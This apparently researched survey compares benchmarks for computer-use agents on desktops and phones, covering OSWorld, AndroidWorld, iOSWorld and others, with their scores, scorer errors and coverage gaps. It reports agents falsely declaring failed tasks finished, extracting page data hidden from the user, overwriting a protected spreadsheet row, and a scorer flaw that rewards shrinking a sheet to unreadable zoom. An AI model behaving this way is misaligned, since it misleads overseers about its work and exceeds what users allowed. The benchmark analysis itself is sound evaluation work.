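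Two benchmarks apply the same method to other desktops. Windows Agent Arena has 154 tasks on Windows 11. The agent introduced with it completed 19.5% of them in 2024, compared with 74.5% for a person. macOSWorld, from 2025, has 202 tasks in 30 Mac applications, available in five languages. The best commercial agents completed a little over 30%. Both results come from models several generations old, so they can't show how well a current agent uses Windows or a Mac. A recent score on OSWorld can't show this either.

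Epoch AI doubts that OSWorld's restriction to Linux is a big problem, because developers probably train their models on the more popular systems as well. This is plausible, but it is a guess about training data, and a buyer still wouldn't know whether an agent can use a particular Windows accounting program. Linux dominates partly because the grading scripts have to be rewritten for another system's files and settings. A model that judges from screenshots would be easier to move to another system. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tested such judges on several operating systems, measuring their accuracy, how well their confidence matched it, and how often they agreed.

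### Which files appear, and how agents handle them

OSWorld's tasks involve spreadsheets, CSV tables, text documents, presentations and images. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, adds more specialised material, and agents have to follow instructions in a PDF, extract amounts from receipts, reconstruct a part from an engineering drawing and edit a video's timeline. Working with a file is usually only part of the task. In a reimbursement task, for example, the agent must match receipts and e-tickets in an email account with charges on a bank's website, then enter the right amounts in an expenses form.

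Agents often don't open a file in the application a person would use. In the spreadsheet task, an agent can fill the blank cells with a Python program once it has worked out which file is open. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl and pandas, two Python packages that can handle spreadsheets, when asked to collect contact details from several documents into an Excel table. Epoch AI also saw agents download such packages even when their scaffold had no tool for running code.

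*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) measured how common this is. Across its 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its actions to code, programming interfaces and direct work on files. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to that kind of work and about 37% to the graphical interface. These figures come from a single run per model, so they don't establish which approach works better.

An agent that works on a file through code instead of the application can damage or omit things the application would normally maintain. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In a video task, it produced a file that looked similar to the intended result but lacked the editable timeline. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface in the purchasing task and preserved the workbook's structure, but it failed because it missed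 one person's approval in another system.

An audit should therefore record the file and the application separately, as with GAIA's fast-food sales file. The list of applications on a benchmark's home page shows which ones are installed, but finding out which ones the agents used requires reading the logs.

### Whether a desktop task needs the screen

Epoch AI's analysis of OSWorld found that about 15% of the tasks could be done using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. One author judged every task, and the other reviewed a random sample of those judgments. In one of these terminal-only tasks, the agent has to force a frozen word processor to close from the command line, so the terminal is the intended tool. In another, it has to install an extension in a code editor, which takes either a few clicks or a single command.

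In a further 30% of OSWorld tasks, the agent could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. It may still need the screen, for instance to find out which document is open, but it can skip most of the skilled mouse work. These tasks therefore need a different code from the 15% in which the agent can avoid the screen. Together, the two groups make up about 45% of OSWorld.

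If an agent completes 83% of OSWorld's tasks, it must have completed at least 69% of those that really depend on the graphical interface. These make up 55% of the benchmark, and even an agent that got all of the other 45% right would need another 38 percentage points from them to reach 83%. An agent that scores 40% could have done so without completing any of them. Shortcuts therefore made OSWorld scores very hard to interpret when the best agents scored 40%, but they leave much less doubt at 83%. This calculation takes Epoch AI's classification as exact and ignores faulty tasks.

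Some agents with no command-line tool score close to the best entry on OSWorld-Verified. *Qwen-CUA* reports 86.2% from screenshots alone, with no accessibility tree and no shell (the program that carries out typed commands). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% under similar restrictions. The best entry of any kind is 90.2%. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that agents with code tools scored considerably higher than those without, so the gap appears to have shrunk.

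Even these agents may not have done everything by pointing and clicking. "Screen-only" restricts only what the scaffold supplies, so an agent that can use a mouse and keyboard can still open Ubuntu's terminal and type commands. In *OSWorld 2.0*'s tests, every agent worked from screenshots, yet typed terminal commands made up about a quarter of all actions.

Newer tasks still allow shortcuts. *OSWorld 2.0* examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks. In about 14%, they extracted hidden information from an application, for example by using a browser's programming functions to read data that the page didn't display. This is poor evidence that the agent can read the page, and on a real system it may exceed what the user has allowed, though some users would welcome the efficiency.

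A benchmark can also include code openly. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran OSWorld 2.0 with a scaffold that offers both a mouse and a command line. This setup fairly measures how much work an agent can finish, but its results should be reported separately from those of agents with only a mouse and keyboard, because the two setups test different platforms on the same tasks.

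### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

By mid-2026 the best models completed about 83% of OSWorld. When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June, the best result was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. The platform changed least between the two versions. OSWorld 2.0 builds on the same system and keeps many of the same applications, so the lower score doesn't show that agents can't use desktops.

A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one of the 108 workflows, compared with about two minutes for an OSWorld task. The workflows involve an average of 2.44 applications or services each, up from 1.35. Email or chat messages may arrive during a task and change the requirements, and in some tasks the agent has to ask a simulated user for missing information. The benchmark also hosts 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so it tests web use much more than its name suggests.

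OSWorld marks each task as a pass or a fail, while OSWorld 2.0 checks an average of about 27 points per task. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, distinguishes full completion from the partial score. Full completion, also called binary accuracy, is the share of tasks in which every check passes, and the partial score is the average share of checks passed. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

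Full completion is a harsh standard when a task has many checks. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 checks, independently of the others, would finish the task only 44% of the time. Real failures aren't independent. Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of the checks and finished a fifth of the tasks, but if its failures were independent, it would have finished almost none. It must therefore have got some tasks completely right and done badly on others.

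Length clearly contributes to the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. But length doesn't explain all of the difficulty, because agents also struggled with many tasks that people finish quickly. In one, a promotional window keeps moving across a booking site. People close it without thinking, but by the time the agent has studied the screenshot and clicked the close button, the window has moved.

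One way to isolate the effect of length would be to join existing tasks, as *ChainWorld* (2026) does with compatible OSWorld tasks that already have checking scripts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSWorld-Pro* that the joined tasks are only loosely connected. An agent may do five jobs in a row without having to keep track of a purchase order's budget from the first to the last.

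Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after June, but many of the published figures are partial scores. One example is the 72.6% on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which should be compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not the 20.6% for full completion. The GPT-6 Astra score also comes from a later release of the benchmark and from a subset of tasks that works without internet access. Steel, a site that tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% full completion, with a warning that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. The highest full-completion figure in early December 2026 was 44.33%, for Claude Opus 5, on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark.

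| Source | Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, all 108 tasks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | August release, offline subset |
| Steel | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading |
| Snorkel AI | Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.33% | 77.67% | Maximum effort; release not stated |
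| Snorkel AI | Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.43% | 68.31% | Maximum effort; release not stated |

The last two rows have the same model, effort and tool setting, but their full completion rates differ by 13 points, or about 14 tasks. Snorkel AI gives no reason. Different releases of the benchmark could explain the gap, since the August release changed both tasks and grading. Either way, full completion has risen well above 20.6%, and a range of 31% to 44% is a fairer summary than the top figure alone.

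### Other Linux desktops

Wang and colleagues' OSWorld-Pro tests agents on a variety of Linux desktops. It has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The tasks use 31 applications, compared with OSWorld's 13, and the environments include 19 versions of Linux and different window systems. A task counts as complete when a judge model finds that the agent achieved every feasible subgoal. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second human.

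Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 77.7%. MiniMax M3, a model with published weights, scored 28.9%, compared with 75.2% on OSWorld. It got 40.2% on tasks with less familiar applications and 10.1% on tasks with unfamiliar versions of Linux, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 76.1% and 78.5%. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the operating system, but both models were given the same tasks and only MiniMax M3 did worse on the Linux group.

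Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress towards a subgoal, compared with 78.2% of its keyboard actions and 92.5% of Opus 4.8's clicks. MiniMax M3 often misses what it clicks on, yet it scored 75.2% on OSWorld. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that many OSWorld tasks can be finished from the keyboard, which could explain that score. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and OSWorld-Pro's longer tasks also give a model that clicks poorly more chances to fail.

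### When the scorer is wrong

All these percentages are accurate only if the scorer marks successful runs as successes. In July 2026, Dong and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed every run on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong.

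| Benchmark | Failures checked | Success marked as failure | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The samples are small, so the rates for individual benchmarks are rough. For all five together, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The causes of the errors are clearer. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, and OSWorld's scripts didn't account for some valid solutions. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. WorkArena, which checks records in a business system, had no detected errors.

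XLANG Lab had found similar problems when it revised OSWorld in 2025. One task was to join two CSV files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the header rows, so the scorer had to accept every reasonable way of joining them. In another task, the scorer treated changing a code editor's background as impossible, although an extension could do it.

Wrongly rejected successes can be added back in a rough calculation. If s is the reported success rate and f is the share of failures that were really successes, then

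corrected rate = s + (1 − s) × f

For OSWorld, f was 8/57, or 14.0%. Correcting for this would raise a reported score of 40% to 48.4%, but a score of 83% only to 85.4%, since fewer failures remain to correct. This value of f is specific to the runs that Dong and colleagues sampled, and it probably rises as agents improve. Stronger agents pass more of the sound tasks, so faulty tasks make up a larger share of their failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) provides limited evidence of this. Its automatic verifier passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official scorer had failed, and the official scorer was wrong in about 18 of them. That proportion doesn't apply to failures in general, because the verifier and the scorer disagreed on all 28 runs.

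The formula also leaves out errors in the agent's favour. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they can't estimate how many passes were undeserved. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task that asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet displayed at 260%. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have serious faults, counting wrongful passes, wrongful failures, and tasks that are broken or hopelessly ambiguous.

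Scoring errors and coverage gaps can both make a benchmark score misleading, but they need different fixes. In a scoring error, the benchmark recorded the wrong result for a task the agent attempted, so someone can replay the run, correct the scoring script and score it again. A coverage gap can only be fixed by adding tasks. For example, OSWorld's 369 tasks don't test Excel on Windows, so even perfect scoring would give no result for it.

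An AssistantBench question is broken if a CAPTCHA blocks the page the agent needs. The question is still listed as web coverage, but it doesn't test how the agent handles that page. If the fault lasts, the question should be removed from both the score and the count of web tasks.

Even when a benchmark correctly marks a run as failed, the cause may have little to do with the channel it is supposed to test. Dong and colleagues traced 122 genuine failures to their earliest decisive mistake. Only 13.9% came from carrying out actions, such as clicking in the wrong place or losing information between steps. Another 35.2% came from planning, and 39.3% from failing to check results or react to them. In one WorkArena run, the agent found the "ALL RESULTS" button but clicked it 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

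## Phones: Android, iOS and tasks that span devices

Phone benchmarks work much like OSWorld, but nearly all run on Android. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that put iOS at 58% to 60% of mobile use in the United States, so an Android score is weak evidence of how well an agent would perform on the phones most Americans use.

### Why Android came first

A research group can run many virtual Android phones on an ordinary server and reset each one after every task. The Android emulator is free and runs on a laptop, and AndroidWorld needs only 2 GB of memory and 8 GB of disk space, according to Rawles and colleagues.

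Android also lets outside software read what many apps have stored. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes how AndroidWorld's scorers inspect the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer. If the task is to text somebody, the scorer checks the phone's message database for the right number and words. It doesn't need the app's source code or anyone to judge a screenshot. Another Android tool, UIAutomator, supplies the accessibility tree.

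iOS is closed. The most detailed description of an iPhone screen that outside software can get comes from XCUITest, Apple's framework for testing apps, which requires a Mac running Apple's developer software, Xcode. The iPhone simulator comes with Xcode too. It can't install apps from the App Store, so researchers who use it need apps that they can build from source code.

An iOS benchmark is still possible. The project page for *iOSWorld* lists macOS and Xcode 26 or later as requirements and explains how to rent a Mac from Amazon's cloud service. Jang and colleagues found that a Mac Studio with 36 GB of memory can safely run eight simulated iPhones at once. But a lab whose servers run Linux has to buy or rent Macs. Apple's restrictive virtualisation licences are another obstacle, and *JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) left iOS and macOS out of its multi-device benchmark because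 of them.

### From recorded screens to AndroidWorld

Android in the Wild, which Google researchers released in 2023, is a collection of recorded demonstrations. Rawles and colleagues list it as having 30,378 tasks in at least 357 apps and websites, but no live phone for an agent to use.

AndroidWorld came a year later, from some of the same researchers. It has only 116 tasks in 20 apps, but agents carry them out on a live phone. Every run uses the same emulated Pixel 6 with Android 13 and the same app versions. The apps need no login and keep their data on the phone, which makes them easy to reset and check but rules out a lot of what people do with phones. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that AndroidWorld has no shopping or workplace chat apps, and that only 9.5% of its tasks involve more than one app.

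AndroidWorld picks names and dates at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of taps, but *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* finds this variation limited. The benchmark doesn't systematically change the look of the interface or the data already in the apps, and it doesn't automatically check that every random combination gives a task an agent can complete.

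An agent can succeed on an AndroidWorld task without operating the screen. Besides taps and swipes, the environment offers a few functions, such as `send_text_message`. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) runs agents on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld with command-line tools instead of the phone's screen. An audit should therefore record which actions the scaffold allowed, as with OSWorld.

### Whether AndroidWorld still separates models

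When AndroidWorld launched, the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, compared with 80.0% for people. In July 2026, *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reported 82.6% for the model it introduced, 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, 70.7% for GPT-5.4-Pro and 56.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores span almost 27 points, which is wide enough to help distinguish between the models.

The highest scores are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the best agents on AndroidWorld's leaderboard exceeded 90% and that the benchmark was close to saturation. But some high scores have fallen when other researchers repeated the tests. *AndroidFlux* (2026) ran several systems on all 116 tasks, and tested some of those systems both on a standard emulator and inside Docker, which packages software to run on different machines.

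| System | Score its developers reported | Rerun on emulator | Rerun in Docker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.6% | 48.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 54.3% | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 73.3% | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| FinalRun | 97.4% | Not run | 71.6% |

FinalRun lost about 26 points. The two reruns of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B differ by 25 points, and which of the two Qwen models scores higher depends on the column. A gap that large probably reflects a technical problem in one of the runs, but a reader who saw only the Docker column would conclude that the larger model was much worse at using phones.

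Step limits also affect scores. *Coati* (2026) tested agents with reported scores of about 90% on AndroidWorld under the benchmark's official limit, which is about ten steps for a simple task. Their developers' released settings allow up to about 120. The agents scored lower under the official limit, mostly because they ran out of steps rather than because they made wrong decisions. A patient user might not mind the extra steps, but scores under such different limits are not comparable.

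AndroidWorld can still detect differences under fixed conditions. *PACT* (2026) compared four ways of training the same model, and the resulting versions completed 70, 71, 73 and 80 of the 116 tasks. With so few tasks, a success rate near 65% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because all four versions attempted the same tasks, but the first three are still indistinguishable.

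AndroidWorld can separate weak agents from good ones when one group tests them all with the same limits, but it can't rank agents that score above 90% in different papers.

A good score on AndroidWorld also doesn't guarantee success on a real phone. *HyMobileAgent* includes tests in Chinese on physical phones. Its own model completed only 42.0% of those tasks, and UI-Venus 1.5 completed 9.7%, down from 77.6% on AndroidWorld. The two models were five points apart on AndroidWorld but 32 points apart on the physical phones. The tasks, language and devices all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the lower scores.

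### MobileWorld and SPA-Bench

MobileWorld has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 62.2% of the tasks involve more than one app. An agent based on GPT-5 needed an average of 27.8 steps per task, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld. To cover workplace chat, Kong and colleagues ran their own server for Mattermost, an open-source alternative to Slack. The scorer can then read the server's database to check whether a message arrived.

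Some of MobileWorld's difficulty comes from having to ask for missing information or use outside tools. In 22.4% of the tasks, the instruction leaves out something essential, and the agent has to ask for it from a language model playing the user. For example, the agent might have to email Kevin when his address isn't on the phone. Another 19.9% of the tasks supply outside functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. In one of these, the agent uses a function to fetch a document from the code-hosting site GitHub, then posts a summary in Mattermost by touch.

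The best agent in December 2025, which used one model to plan and another component to carry out the plan, completed 51.7% of MobileWorld's tasks. The best single model completed 20.9%. Most single models scored below 10% on tasks that require asking the user a question and close to zero on tasks that require outside functions. A model could therefore get a low overall score even if it taps accurately, because it never asks for missing information. The results for the other 58% of tasks show how well a model uses the touchscreen alone.

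*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) uses commercial apps instead. Its 340 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, involve 58 third-party apps, and agents may encounter advertisements and pop-ups. In one set of tasks, the agent finds a McDonald's on the delivery app Deliveroo and adds fries to the basket. Even the hardest version ends before the agent places an order.

Using real apps makes resetting and scoring harder. A snapshot restores the phone but not the data on a company's server, so the researchers have to undo some changes by hand, such as channel subscriptions. They also can't check results in the company's database. For a task in a single app, the scorer first searches the screenshots for text that should appear when the task is done, then sends promising runs to a model that examines the screenshots and actions. Compared with human judgments, this method has an F1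 score of 90.5%. F1 falls when a scorer accepts failed runs or rejects successful ones. Tasks that span several apps need a different method, which has an F1 score of 84.5%.

Other Android benchmarks have narrower aims, such as OmniGUI, which adds sound and video to phone tasks, and MobileSafetyBench, which covers safety.

### iOSWorld

Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released iOSWorld in June 2026. It tests agents on a simulated iPhone belonging to Jordan Avery, a fictional San Francisco professional. The phone has 26 apps built or adapted for the benchmark. Most are modelled on familiar apps, such as MyBank on Chase, QuickBite on DoorDash and QuickChat on WhatsApp. The apps' data are consistent, so a Chipotle order in QuickBite also appears as a charge in MyBank and a receipt in Mail.

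There are 133 tasks:

- 27 use a single app, such as setting an alarm for 6:45 labelled "Gym".
- 60 carry information between two and eight apps, such as finding the bank charge and the receipt for a food order and noting any difference in price.
- 46 "memory" tasks depend on a habit that the agent has to work out from the data. In one, it must find Jordan's most common route in a taxi app and request a ride along it.

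Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted the tasks from the apps' code and data. People then carried out all 175 candidate tasks by hand and corrected 44, some of which involved flights that didn't exist.

A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges whether each run passes based on the screenshots, the actions and the agent's final answer. Four people checked 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the judge on 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. The judge made no errors about whether the agent had tapped or selected the right item, but it was wrong on about 15% of the criteria about what the agent reported.

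The choice of judge can change the score considerably. Human judges passed 35.2% of those 128 runs, GPT-5.4 Mini passed 39.1%, and the larger GPT-5.4 passed 20.3%. The more capable model wasn't a better judge here, and an iOSWorld score from a different judge isn't comparable with the published ones.

### What the accessibility tree adds on an iPhone

Jang and colleagues tested six models both with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus an accessibility tree of up to 200 elements from XCUITest.

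| Model | Screenshots only | Screenshots and tree | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.3% | 51.9% | +25.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.6% | 46.6% | +18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | 39.8% | +19.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 26.3% | 15.8% | −10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.8% | 28.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 12.8% | 10.5% | −2.3 |

Opus 4.6 gained most on the memory tasks, where it went from 8.7% to 54.3%. On single-app tasks it went from 70.4% to 81.5%.

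According to the paper's description, the second setting also lets the agent launch or close an app by name, open a web address, and tap an element by its identifier. The tree gives the coordinates of each element, which the agent can use directly as tap targets, and it can list items that are off the screen. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of the tree and the extra actions, including more accurate taps and easier navigation.

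The paper is inconsistent about app launching, so how much it helped Opus is unclear. Of the 26 tasks that Opus failed with screenshots but passed with the tree, the paper reports that about 70% involved trouble with the home screen or with switching apps, which a launch action would remove. But its table of available actions lists no launch action for the Claude and OpenAI models, and its usage counts show that they never used one. Gemini 3 Flash could launch apps, and launches made up 18% of its actions, yet its score hardly changed.

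The step limit probably also contributed to the gap. Runs could last at most 50 steps, and with screenshots alone Opus used an average of 49.4 steps on memory tasks. With the tree, its success rate on those tasks rose from 17% after 30 steps to 54% after 50. A higher limit might have let the slower, screenshot-only agent catch up somewhat.

The result for GPT-5.4 Mini needs even more caution. Jang and colleagues suggest that the tree, which adds about 3,100 tokens (small units of text) to each step, overwhelms smaller models. But in the paper's check for judge bias, this model does better with the tree, scoring 33.6% compared with 15.6% with screenshots. The check covers 128 runs in each setting, and the researchers warn that its rates aren't the main results. If each run is a different task, leaving out five tasks can't turn 15.8% into 33.6%, so the runs or the grading must have differed.

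The same problem affects Opus. Its score of 51.9% is 69 passes out of 133 tasks, so any 128 of them would include at least 64 passes, or 50%. But the judge passed only 39.1% of the 128 runs that people checked. The human check is good evidence about the judge, but it evidently didn't cover the exact results in the table.

The screenshot-only column is the better guide for a product that runs on a customer's iPhone, because XCUITest is a developer tool and Jang and colleagues treat the scores with the tree as an upper bound. With or without the tree, the scores are a poor guide to current agents, because the models tested are no longer the latest. Anthropic, for example, has since released Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

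The logs also reveal problems specific to iPhones. When Opus was given only screenshots, about 10% of its taps were immediately followed by another tap within 60 pixels, which suggests it had missed a small target and tried again. iPhones have no universal back button, so users often go back by swiping from the left edge of the screen. Only 1.1% of the frontier models' swipes were of this kind. AndroidWorld provides a "go back" action, so it can't reveal this weakness.

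### What replica apps leave out

Because iOSWorld uses invented data and no outside services, every run starts from the same state and puts no real person's money at risk. But this setup also means agents don't have to deal with expired logins, security codes, advertisements, slow connections or changes to an app's layout. The benchmark also leaves out web browsing because other benchmarks cover it, and its 26 apps don't include Settings or the camera.

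The replicas may also make the accessibility tree look more useful than it is. They had to include accessibility identifiers, but developers of real apps don't always label their buttons. If a real banking app's tree omitted half the controls, the gain from adding the tree would probably be smaller than in the table.

*UINavBench*, by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues at Apple, had already tested agents on real apps, with 116 tasks in 36 apps on physical devices running iOS 18.1. The tasks are unrelated to AndroidWorld's, which also number 116. The apps include Apple's Notes and Calendar as well as Amazon, Spotify, YouTube and TikTok. The agent sees and controls each device remotely. Along with the screenshot, it gets a list of elements that a model has detected in the image, so it doesn't depend on the apps' own labels.

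Jang and colleagues call iOSWorld the first interactive benchmark on a native iOS simulator. That claim depends on the word "simulator", since UINavBench is also interactive. Shen and colleagues' OS-Omni also includes an iOS simulator.

Using real apps limits what UINavBench can test. It excludes tasks that need a payment, a camera or motion sensor, or other hardware such as a smart vacuum cleaner. After an agent follows a podcast, a script has to unfollow it. Agrawal and colleagues also considered that playing a song many times could make it look more popular than it is. They silence several system notifications to keep runs comparable, although handling unexpected notifications is part of using a phone.

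The best agent on UINavBench completed 40% of the tasks. Most of the agents used GPT-4o as their planner, so the result is several model generations old. It isn't comparable with iOSWorld's scores because the two benchmarks differ in their apps, tasks, models and scoring.

Some tests use saved iPhone screens instead of a working phone. ScreenSpot shows a model a screenshot, sometimes from iOS, and asks it to locate an element. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMBench-GUI covers six platforms, including iOS. Part of MMBench-GUI consists of questions about screenshots. A comparison table could fairly list both tests as covering iOS, but tests on still images have the same limits as tests on recorded screens.

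### Phones presented as functions

Meta's Gaia2 has an environment called Mobile, but the agent has no screen to touch. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes apps such as Email and Calendar, filled with an invented person's data, which the agent uses by calling tools. The name is as misleading as AgentBench's "Operating System". A good score shows that an agent can manage someone's appointments and messages through tool calls, but it is no evidence that the agent can find the right icon on a screen.

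Gaia2's scorer compares every state-changing action with a list of required actions, and a language model judges free text, such as the wording of an email. This comparison is stricter than AndroidWorld's check of the final state. Caciolai and colleagues found that it can fail an agent for making a harmless mistake and correcting it, even when the final state is correct.

Working only in text makes some experiments easy. Caciolai and colleagues machine-translated the tasks and the apps' contents into ten languages without changing the underlying structure. All seven agents scored lower than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Doing the same for 26 touch-operated apps would also mean translating every menu and checking that longer words still fit on the buttons.

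AppWorld, from 2024, takes a similar approach. Agents write code that can call 457 functions in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. Both benchmarks belong with API-Bank in the "functions" column, though their tasks are much more complex than filling in a calendar entry.

iOSWorld includes a direct comparison of functions with touch. Jang and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 35B-A3B on the same 133 tasks with the same judge and step limit, but gave it functions for each app, such as `mybank.send_zelle`, instead of general touch actions. It could still see screenshots. Its success rate rose from 12.8% to 24.8%, and the average share of criteria it met rose from 33% to 68%. With functions, it booked a restaurant table in 17 steps. By touch, it got stuck on a filter menu and used all 50 steps without making a reservation.

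This model scored nearly twice as high with functions as it did by touch, so its score with functions would overstate how well it can use the same apps by touch. The experiment tested only one fairly small model, and a model that taps more accurately might gain less from functions. Even with functions, the model still failed three quarters of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lies in planning the work and finishing every part of it.

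### Tasks that span devices

People often start a job on one device and finish it on another. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite a diary study in which people used devices one after another within a single task in 37% of the recorded cases of multi-device use. An agent that can use a phone and a computer separately may still lose track of which one has the file it needs.

*CRAB* (2024) was an early attempt to test this, using an Ubuntu desktop and an Android phone. In one of its set-ups, a main agent sends instructions to a sub-agent for each device. Each sub-agent sees a screenshot with numbered elements and either acts on its device or skips its turn. Only 18 of CRAB's tasks involve both devices, and Chen, Lu and colleagues object that these tasks don't include realistic file transfers.

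JarvisGUI combines Android, Windows and Ubuntu. Its builders first wrote 118 short tasks for single devices and recorded each one's input and output types. A program then joined tasks whose types matched, so a spreadsheet produced by one task could become the input to the next. If the two tasks were on different devices, the program added a file transfer through a private network drive. A language model filtered the results for realism, leaving 150 composite tasks. The builders inspected 50 composite tasks by hand and found imprecise descriptions in four.

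At each step, a planning model sees the screens of all three devices and chooses one device and one action. A second model works out where to click. The table gives the results for HOLO2, the best of the six clicking models, with two planners.

| Tasks | Number | Qwen3-VL-Plus as planner | Kimi K2.6 as planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short, Android | 24 | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| Short, Windows | 38 | 15.8% | 23.7% |
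| Short, Ubuntu | 56 | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Composite, one device | 50 | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Composite, several devices, independent parts | 50 | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Composite, several devices, dependent parts | 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With the Qwen planner, HOLO2 completed 42.4% of the short tasks and 8.0% of the composite ones. The length of the composite tasks could explain this drop, even if switching devices adds no difficulty. They have about three parts each, and an agent with an independent 42.4% chance of completing each part would finish all three only 7.6% of the time (0.424³). Comparing types of composite task gives better evidence that switching devices is hard, since the success rate falls from 16% on one device to 2% on several devices with dependent parts. But file transfers also make the multi-device tasks longer, and 2% is a single success out of 50.

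Phones are also a small part of JarvisGUI. Of the 442 parts of its composite tasks, only 52 run on Android, compared with 187 on Ubuntu and 138 on Windows, and the other 65 are file transfers. A developer mainly interested in phones would learn more from the 24 short Android tasks than from the composite score, although 24 is a very small sample.

DevicesWorld is much larger, with 6,140 tasks, and its tests included stronger models. Its phones are based on AndroidWorld and its Linux computers on OSWorld, and it adds a simulated smart home with 11 kinds of appliance. A task can involve up to four devices. In one example, the agent reads a verification code on one phone and a contact on another, then submits a form in a browser on the computer. The smart home has no screen. The agent queries and controls it through function calls, which a single task may combine with touch.

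Li and colleagues ran five systems on a fixed selection from the 6,140 tasks. UFO³, which uses GPT-5.5 and divides each task among agents for the different devices, completed 12.5%. GPT-5.5 on its own and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 12.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10.5%, and Qwen3.7-Plus completed 9.5%. These rates would fit a selection of 200 tasks, in which case UFO³ would have beaten GPT-5.5 by one task. No system completed a task that involved a phone, a computer and the smart home together.

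In 58.3% of the failed runs, the agent declared the task finished when it wasn't. Most often it had produced the required file, record or setting but got the contents wrong. In the other 41.7%, it ran out of steps or time, often while still looking for information on the first device. About 28.7% of failed runs met at least one of the task's conditions.

Li and colleagues caution against blaming all these failures on coordination, because some began with an ordinary problem on one device, such as a file dialog that the agent couldn't operate. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give the same agent each part of the job separately, along with any information it needs from the other devices. If the agent completed every part but failed the whole job, coordination would be the likely problem.

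CRAB, JarvisGUI and DevicesWorld all use Android for the phone, so none of them tests whether an agent can read a code on an iPhone and type it into a Mac.

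## Images, and how to test whether a task needs them

OSWorld and iOSWorld give the agent a screenshot at every step, mainly so that it can see where to click or tap. Other tasks require the agent to get evidence from an image, for example by checking whether a shirt in a product photo has a collar, reading a value off a chart, or finding the total on a scanned receipt. A benchmark can provide many screenshots and still have no tasks of this second kind.

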